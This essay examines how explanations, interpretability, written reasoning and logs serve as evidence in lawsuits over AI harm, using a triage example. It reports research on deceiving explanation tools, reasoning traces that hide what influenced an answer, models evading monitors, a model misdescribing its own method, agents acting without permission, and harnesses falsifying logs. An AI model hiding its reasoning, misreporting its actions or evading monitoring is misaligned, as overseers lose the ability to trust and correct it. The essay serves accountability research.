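Developers of opaque systems often use a separate program to explain a decision after the system has made it, which is called post-hoc explanation. Some programs, such as LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to one output. Others, such as DiCE, search for counterfactuals, which are changes to the inputs that would have changed the output.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanation programs fail when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests. A complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so the person giving the explanation can choose among many plausible ones. The paper accepts that these programs help when everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers debug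 their own model.

Even a very simple model can have this problem. Suppose a triage system adds a patient's age to three times her pulse and rates her high-risk if the total is at least 324. The chest-pain patient is 48 and has a pulse of 90, so her total is 318 and the system rates her low-risk. One program compares her with the average high-risk patient, who is 68 and has a pulse of 92. Compared with that patient, her age lowers her score by 20 points and her pulse lowers it by 6, so the program gives her age as the main reason. Another program calculates the smallest change that would have altered the rating. Her pulse would have had to be two beats a minute faster, or she would have had to be six years older, so this program gives her pulse as the reason.

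Both explanations are correct. If the patient argues that the system neglects younger people, she will prefer the one about age, and the developer will prefer the one about pulse. (The second program also has to treat one heartbeat and one year as equally large changes, which is another choice.)

Bordt and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement with real data. They trained a model on US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. For one person, SHAP gave a lot of weight to age, while DiCE gave the most weight to capital gains.

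A developer can influence an explanation by choosing the program that generates it, the program's settings, the group of people used for comparison, and the model. On a set of diabetes records, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when the predictions matched. On German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for every applicant. In another test, they trained one model on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on random ones. The first was 96% accurate and the second had learned nothing useful, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

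A court or regulator could remove much of this freedom by fixing the program, settings and comparison group before anyone gets hurt. The developer would still choose the model, and if several worked equally well, it could pick one whose explanations tend to favor the developer.

Bordt and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of testing the system directly. Checking an explanation requires running the system anyway, and an expert who can do that doesn't need the explanation. The patient's expert can ignore the developer's account of why her sex did not matter and test whether it did. This is good advice for a lawsuit over a serious injury, but it helps less when a rejected job applicant will never hire an expert, because the explanation may be her only evidence.

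### Explanations designed to mislead

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave much the same picture after the researchers had scrambled the model's internal numbers. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed that developers could deliberately deceive the explanation programs LIME and SHAP. These programs test a model on many artificial cases, which often don't resemble real people. The researchers built a model that recognised the artificial cases and treated them fairly, but judged real people by race. The programs often named a harmless feature as the reason for its decisions.

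A year later, Slack and colleagues did something similar with counterfactuals. Under their models, two groups of people seemed to need equally large changes to get approved, but after a tiny alteration to the input, one group could get approved with much smaller changes.

An expert who could read the code might catch tricks like these. The ordinary choices that Bordt and colleagues describe are a bigger problem for courts, because it is much harder to object to a developer that picked a reputable program with reasonable settings and happened to get an answer that helped its case.

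Researchers at Stanford and FinRegLab found that some explanation tools reliably identify features that matter to a loan refusal. That result is compatible with the criticism, since several features can matter to one refusal and the lender still chooses which tool to use. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) expected companies to spend heavily on explainable models to limit their legal risk, even if the models became no more accurate or safe. They expected this partly because they thought the AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would reward explanations. They feared that explanation duties would become a "box-ticking" exercise.

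### Models that people can read

A developer can avoid post-hoc explanations by building a model that people can read in the first place. One common type adds up a separate contribution from each input:

score = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(pulse) + *f*₃(blood pressure) + …

Each *f* is a curve that anyone can plot. An expert could see, for instance, that the curve for age drops sharply below 50. The toy triage system is a model of this type, yet it produced two different reasons for one rating. But when both sides can read the model, a developer gains little by mentioning only the patient's pulse, because the patient's expert can calculate the effect of age in a minute.

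Criminal courts use software to interpret DNA mixtures, recognise faces and predict reoffending. For these uses, *Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics* disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. It cites research in which "glass box" models did better than opaque ones. In a larger comparison published in 2025, Sven Kruschel, Nico Hambauer and colleagues tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

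A triage system that uses age, pulse and blood pressure works with this kind of data, so a developer that chose an opaque model for it would have to explain what patients gained. The argument is weaker for a system that reads X-rays or a nurse's free-text notes, because there is no short list of named inputs to plot. Bordt and colleagues also knew of no research on how trustworthy readable models are when their makers want to mislead. A developer could, for example, offer a simple formula whose inputs come from a second, opaque model.

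### Looking inside a model

Researchers have started to trace the internal steps behind large language models' answers. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published such a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. This explanation was plausible but did not match the process the researchers found.

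Researchers can test this kind of evidence by suppressing or changing an internal feature and seeing whether the output changes as their account predicts. Another expert with access to the model can repeat the test, which is an important advantage over a list of influential inputs. But Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the computation.

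The developer has the model and usually the best tools for studying it, and will show the court the analysis that helps its case. The safest use of internal analysis in a lawsuit is to suggest tests. If an analysis suggests that a system ignored the word "indigestion" in the nurse's notes, the patient's expert can delete or replace the word and run the system again to see whether the output changes.

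### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may leave out what influenced the answer. It otherwise looks like an ideal record, because it already exists when the dispute begins, anyone can read it, and it was not written for litigation.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it that did not mention the pattern.

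In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models by asking each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, it was mentioned in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument about the subject of the question and no sign that the hint had changed the answer.

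Written reasoning is better evidence when a model needs it to solve the problem. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had trouble hiding what they were doing from a monitor when a task was too hard to do without writing out the steps. A court might therefore give more weight to a long calculation of a drug dose than to a paragraph defending a yes-or-no answer. But visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable record as newer models solve more hard problems without writing out the steps.

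Suppose the triage system is a language model that wrote "low risk because the patient is young and her pulse is normal". The log proves that the system produced this sentence, but an expert would still have to change the age and rerun the system to find out whether her age affected the rating. The expert should preferably do this many times, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

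### Claims that a log can settle

Logs record events, so they avoid the question of which reason is the true one. They raise the question of whether anything is missing. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, work out when a log can settle a claim about an AI agent. They call a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone gives a verdict:

1. the policy that the agent is supposed to follow, and its version
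2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
3. the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
4. the rule for deciding

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test whatever the logs contain. Article 12 of the AI Act requires logging but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

An auditable claim is *contradicted* if the records show that at least one action broke the policy. It is *supported* if the records show that they captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor reports which record is missing.

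Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails the summaries. The firm says that a person approves every external email. To make this claim auditable, they narrow it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Before the agent sent each email, a person must have approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. The agent keeps a log, a separate authorisation server records the permissions, and a mail gateway records what leaves the firm.

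| Email | What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three records match, and a person approved the permission before the email left | Complied |
| tx-23 | Somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log contains no permission | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's entry names no permission, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
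| A fourth email | It appears in the gateway's record but not in the agent's signed log, and someone else may have used the same account | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 alone contradicts the firm's claim. Even then, the records don't show what the person who clicked "confirm" understood or intended.

The burden of proof matters for the undecidable emails. Zhao and colleagues leave open, as a discussion question, who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed information, but a court has to decide. If the firm has to prove that it followed its policy, it loses on tx-31 because of a lost file, even though a person may well have approved that email.

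### Why an untampered log may be incomplete

Zhao and colleagues also prove that an agent's own log can never fully support a claim of this kind. Suppose the agent logged two emails in March, both sent with permission. It may also have sent a third without permission and not logged it. The log would be identical in either case, but the firm's claim would be false if the agent had sent the third email. Anyone who called the claim supported based on the log alone would then be wrong.

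Security features cannot reveal an email that was never logged. A firm can sign its log, or link the entries in a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry. If the firm also deposits a copy of the latest code with an outsider, it cannot secretly edit earlier entries. But the third email was never in the log, so every signature and code is still valid. Only a record that the agent did not write, such as the gateway's, can reveal that email.

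The proof assumes that the agent and its operators may leave out actions but never invent them, and that the independent records are accurate. Zhao and colleagues did not test their method on a real system. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on the same problem. They studied the harnesses of coding agents, which are the software that connects a language model to its tools and usually writes the log.

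Dai and colleagues made one harness falsify its own log as it worked, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The harness's hash chain was valid every time. A second log that the researchers kept outside the harness exposed all 28 falsifications. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

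Logs can also have gaps that nobody intended. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected some of the model's replies, usually because they contained several tool calls at once, and saved neither the replies nor the rejections. Brandes showed that a record can have the right format and explain nothing. These logs also had the right format and looked complete, but they omitted part of what happened.

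Careful reading did little to reveal whether a log had been altered. The researchers changed one passage in each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people whether the logs they read had been altered. One AI model detected 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Another detected 85% but also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. A panel of volunteers, deciding by majority, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. The volunteers were not judges or forensic experts, but their results suggest that a court with only one log to read may have difficulty telling whether it has been altered.

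Comparing two logs worked much better. With rules fixed in advance, an automatic comparison found 64 of 66 alterations in runs with a new model and did not falsely report invented material in any of the 84 unaltered logs. The tasks were short and came from a single operator, so these figures may not hold in a hospital, but they suggest that having a second record helps more than having a more experienced reader.

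A second record can also contain the same false information as the first. In a further test, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log of messages to the model, so both received the false result. A separate record of how the test program had ended revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. In the hospital, a faulty monitor could cause the same problem by sending the wrong pulse. The developer's log and the hospital's copy would match, and only the ECG printout or the nurse's own note would show the error.

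### Proving a case from one's own log

These results are a problem for a firm that carries the burden of proof, because even a complete log with no bad entries cannot establish that nothing went wrong, while one bad entry in its own log can be enough to defeat its case.

A civil court doesn't require certainty, though. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the triage system was defective, and the developer then produces a log that clears it. Suppose also that a developer with a sound system always has such a log, and that one with a defective system would fake one with probability *a*. The chance that the system was sound is then

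0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6*a*).

If 10% of developers with a defective system would fake the log, the chance is 87% and the developer wins. On the balance of probabilities, it wins if fewer than two-thirds would fake the log. In a court that requires 75% certainty, the limit is about 22%. A developer's own log can therefore meet the burden if the court has reason to think that faking is rare or difficult, and a second record is the most convincing evidence of that.

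Whether a shifted burden leads to such records depends on how sceptical courts are. A developer has a reason to pay for a second log if judges ask who else recorded the event, but not if they accept any signed log. The cost need not be large. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, the outside log had to be only slightly larger than the logs it checked, although the researchers' own way of storing it took up nearly three times the space. The company that supplied the model had also kept copies of all 708 exchanges in one set of runs, and these matched the outside log exactly.

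In the hospital case, the hospital could keep the second record. If its computers save what they sent to the developer's server and what came back, neither side can change or delete an exchange without the risk that the other's copy will reveal it. Matching records are more convincing because the hospital and the developer may blame each other in court. A hospital file that the developer's software created would be weak evidence, because the developer would then have written both records.

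*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work differently. It calls for developers of agents to build logging that captures inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, and for deployers to adapt it to their setting and protect it against tampering. This would produce far more detailed logs than many firms keep now. But if the hospital only protects the log, the developer's software is still the only source of what it records.

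### Testing a system for a court

The Australian case against Trivago shows how an expert can prove what an algorithm does without a full explanation of it. The hotel comparison site advertised that it helped people find the best price. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which won the case in 2020, said that Trivago's ranking often favoured booking sites that paid it more. According to SCL's *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court*, the ACCC's data scientist used test data to infer how much weight the algorithm appeared to give these payments. Snoswell, Fraser and Simcock write in Route Fifty that the court protected Trivago's secrets during disclosure while experts for both sides explained the system.

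The same three researchers used the case as the starting point for a longer study of explanations in lawsuits over harm. Their main point, as Dela Cruz (2022) summarises it in *ACM FAccT 2022*, is that an explanation has to fit the specific facts a claimant must prove. They apply this to misleading conduct, negligence and unsafe products.

This matters because even a good explanation doesn't help a party if it explains something other than what they must prove. The ACCC needed to show what the ranking did across many searches, which it could do by testing a large number of them. The chest-pain patient can use similar tests to argue that the triage system is defective. But to prove negligence, the patient would also need evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

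The case may not be typical, because the ACCC is a public authority with investigators and money, and it was asking about a pattern rather than one person's result. Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed 20 Australian litigators, advocates and scholars for *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, and report that few significant cases about automated decisions have reached the country's courts, with mixed success. In the best-known case, over the "Robodebt" scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, the government agreed to repay more than A$751 million in a settlement that created no binding law.

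American criminal courts have often accepted weaker evidence than a test of the system. Cen and colleagues describe a 2015 California decision that denied access to TrueAllele's source code, partly because published studies had already assessed the program. A New Jersey court took the opposite view in 2021, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies before it.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court held that a defendant could adequately challenge a secret risk score because he could see the score and check the information that went into it. Cen and colleagues object that one set of inputs and one output cannot show whether the score came from facts about the person or from a flaw that affects a whole group. The patient's log has the same limitation, so her expert also needs to run other patients' data through the model, which requires a preserved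 copy and enough computing power. Cen and colleagues argue that such access, together with logs, can sometimes replace access to the model's internals. This access also lets the developer keep its code secret, so a court may be more willing to order it.

### Judges and jurors

A faithful explanation is of little use if the court misreads it. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) tested counterfactual explanations, which show how a tool's recommendation would change if the facts were slightly different, on eight sitting American state judges. The judges thought aloud while using a tool that recommends whether to release a defendant before trial. At first they mistook the changed facts for real facts about the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them because they saw their job as deciding about the actual person, and the explanations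 did not alter their decisions.

Eight judges are a small sample, and they were deciding whether to release someone, not whether software was defective. A hypothetical change is much more relevant to deciding whether software is defective. If the patient's expert shows that the system would have rated a man with her symptoms high-risk, that comparison is itself evidence of the defect. The expert will probably still have to spend time explaining that the man is hypothetical.

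Jurors, by contrast, may trust technical evidence too easily. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) gave people transcripts of an invented trial in which a bullet was the only evidence against the defendant. Only some versions included a bullet-matching algorithm or visual aids. Participants mostly rated the evidence as highly reliable, credible and scientific whichever version they read. The study doesn't show that explanations make no difference, because so many answers were near the top of the scale that the researchers could not detect small differences. It does suggest that jurors would be inclined to trust a developer's expert from the start.

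The other side should therefore be able to test what the expert presents. European human rights law requires "equality of arms", under which each party must have a reasonable chance to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent. If a patient receives the developer's explanation but cannot run the model, she can question the system's accuracy but cannot check whether the explanation is accurate. So a court that allows the explanation as evidence should either give her enough access to test it or give the explanation very little weight.

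Companies also have little commercial reason to design explanations for people like her. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) points out that explanations in medical software tend to serve doctors, who use the product, more than patients, who are subject to its decisions. The patient's lawyer needs a different explanation from either of them, and may be unable to interpret raw data even after obtaining it. A developer that expected to carry the burden of proof would have a reason to produce material that lawyers can use, but it would design that material for its own lawyers.

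### What the patient can prove

Suppose the developer kept the patient's log and the exact model that rated her, the hospital kept its own copy of the exchange, and the court lets her expert run the model.

| Fact | Logs | Repeated tests of the preserved model | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system received her correct details and rated her low-risk | Yes, if both copies agree and match her medical notes | Can confirm that these inputs produce this rating | No |
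| The nurse opened the rating before sending her home | Yes, if the software recorded it | No | No |
| Her age or sex changed the rating | No, but they supply the inputs to test | Yes | Can suggest what to test |
| The system misses more heart attacks in women | Only with many patients' logs and their later diagnoses | Yes, given a suitable set of patients with known diagnoses | No |
| A careful developer would have found the problem | No | Can show what reasonable testing would have revealed | No |
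| The rating led the nurse to discharge her | Partly | No | No |
| Earlier treatment would have limited the damage | No | No | No |

Tests of the preserved model provide most of the evidence about the defect. They also help check that the developer has handed over the right model. If the model's rating for the patient's original inputs differs from the logged one, and chance cannot explain the difference, either it is the wrong model or the log is wrong. A match is weaker evidence, because a later version might give her the same rating. It becomes stronger if the log contains the exact risk score and the expert can reproduce many other patients' scores from that evening.

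The most valuable steps for the developer are therefore to store complete inputs, keep every version of the model used to treat patients, and let someone else hold a copy of the exchanges. If the version involved in an accident no longer exists, an explanation tool bought afterward cannot replace it.

The facts in the last two rows depend mainly on people. The nurse can testify about why she sent the patient home, and logs from other nights could show how often she overrode a low rating. Doctors can estimate what earlier treatment would have achieved. Even if the triage system were perfectly inspectable, the patient would still have to prove both facts, unless the law presumes them.
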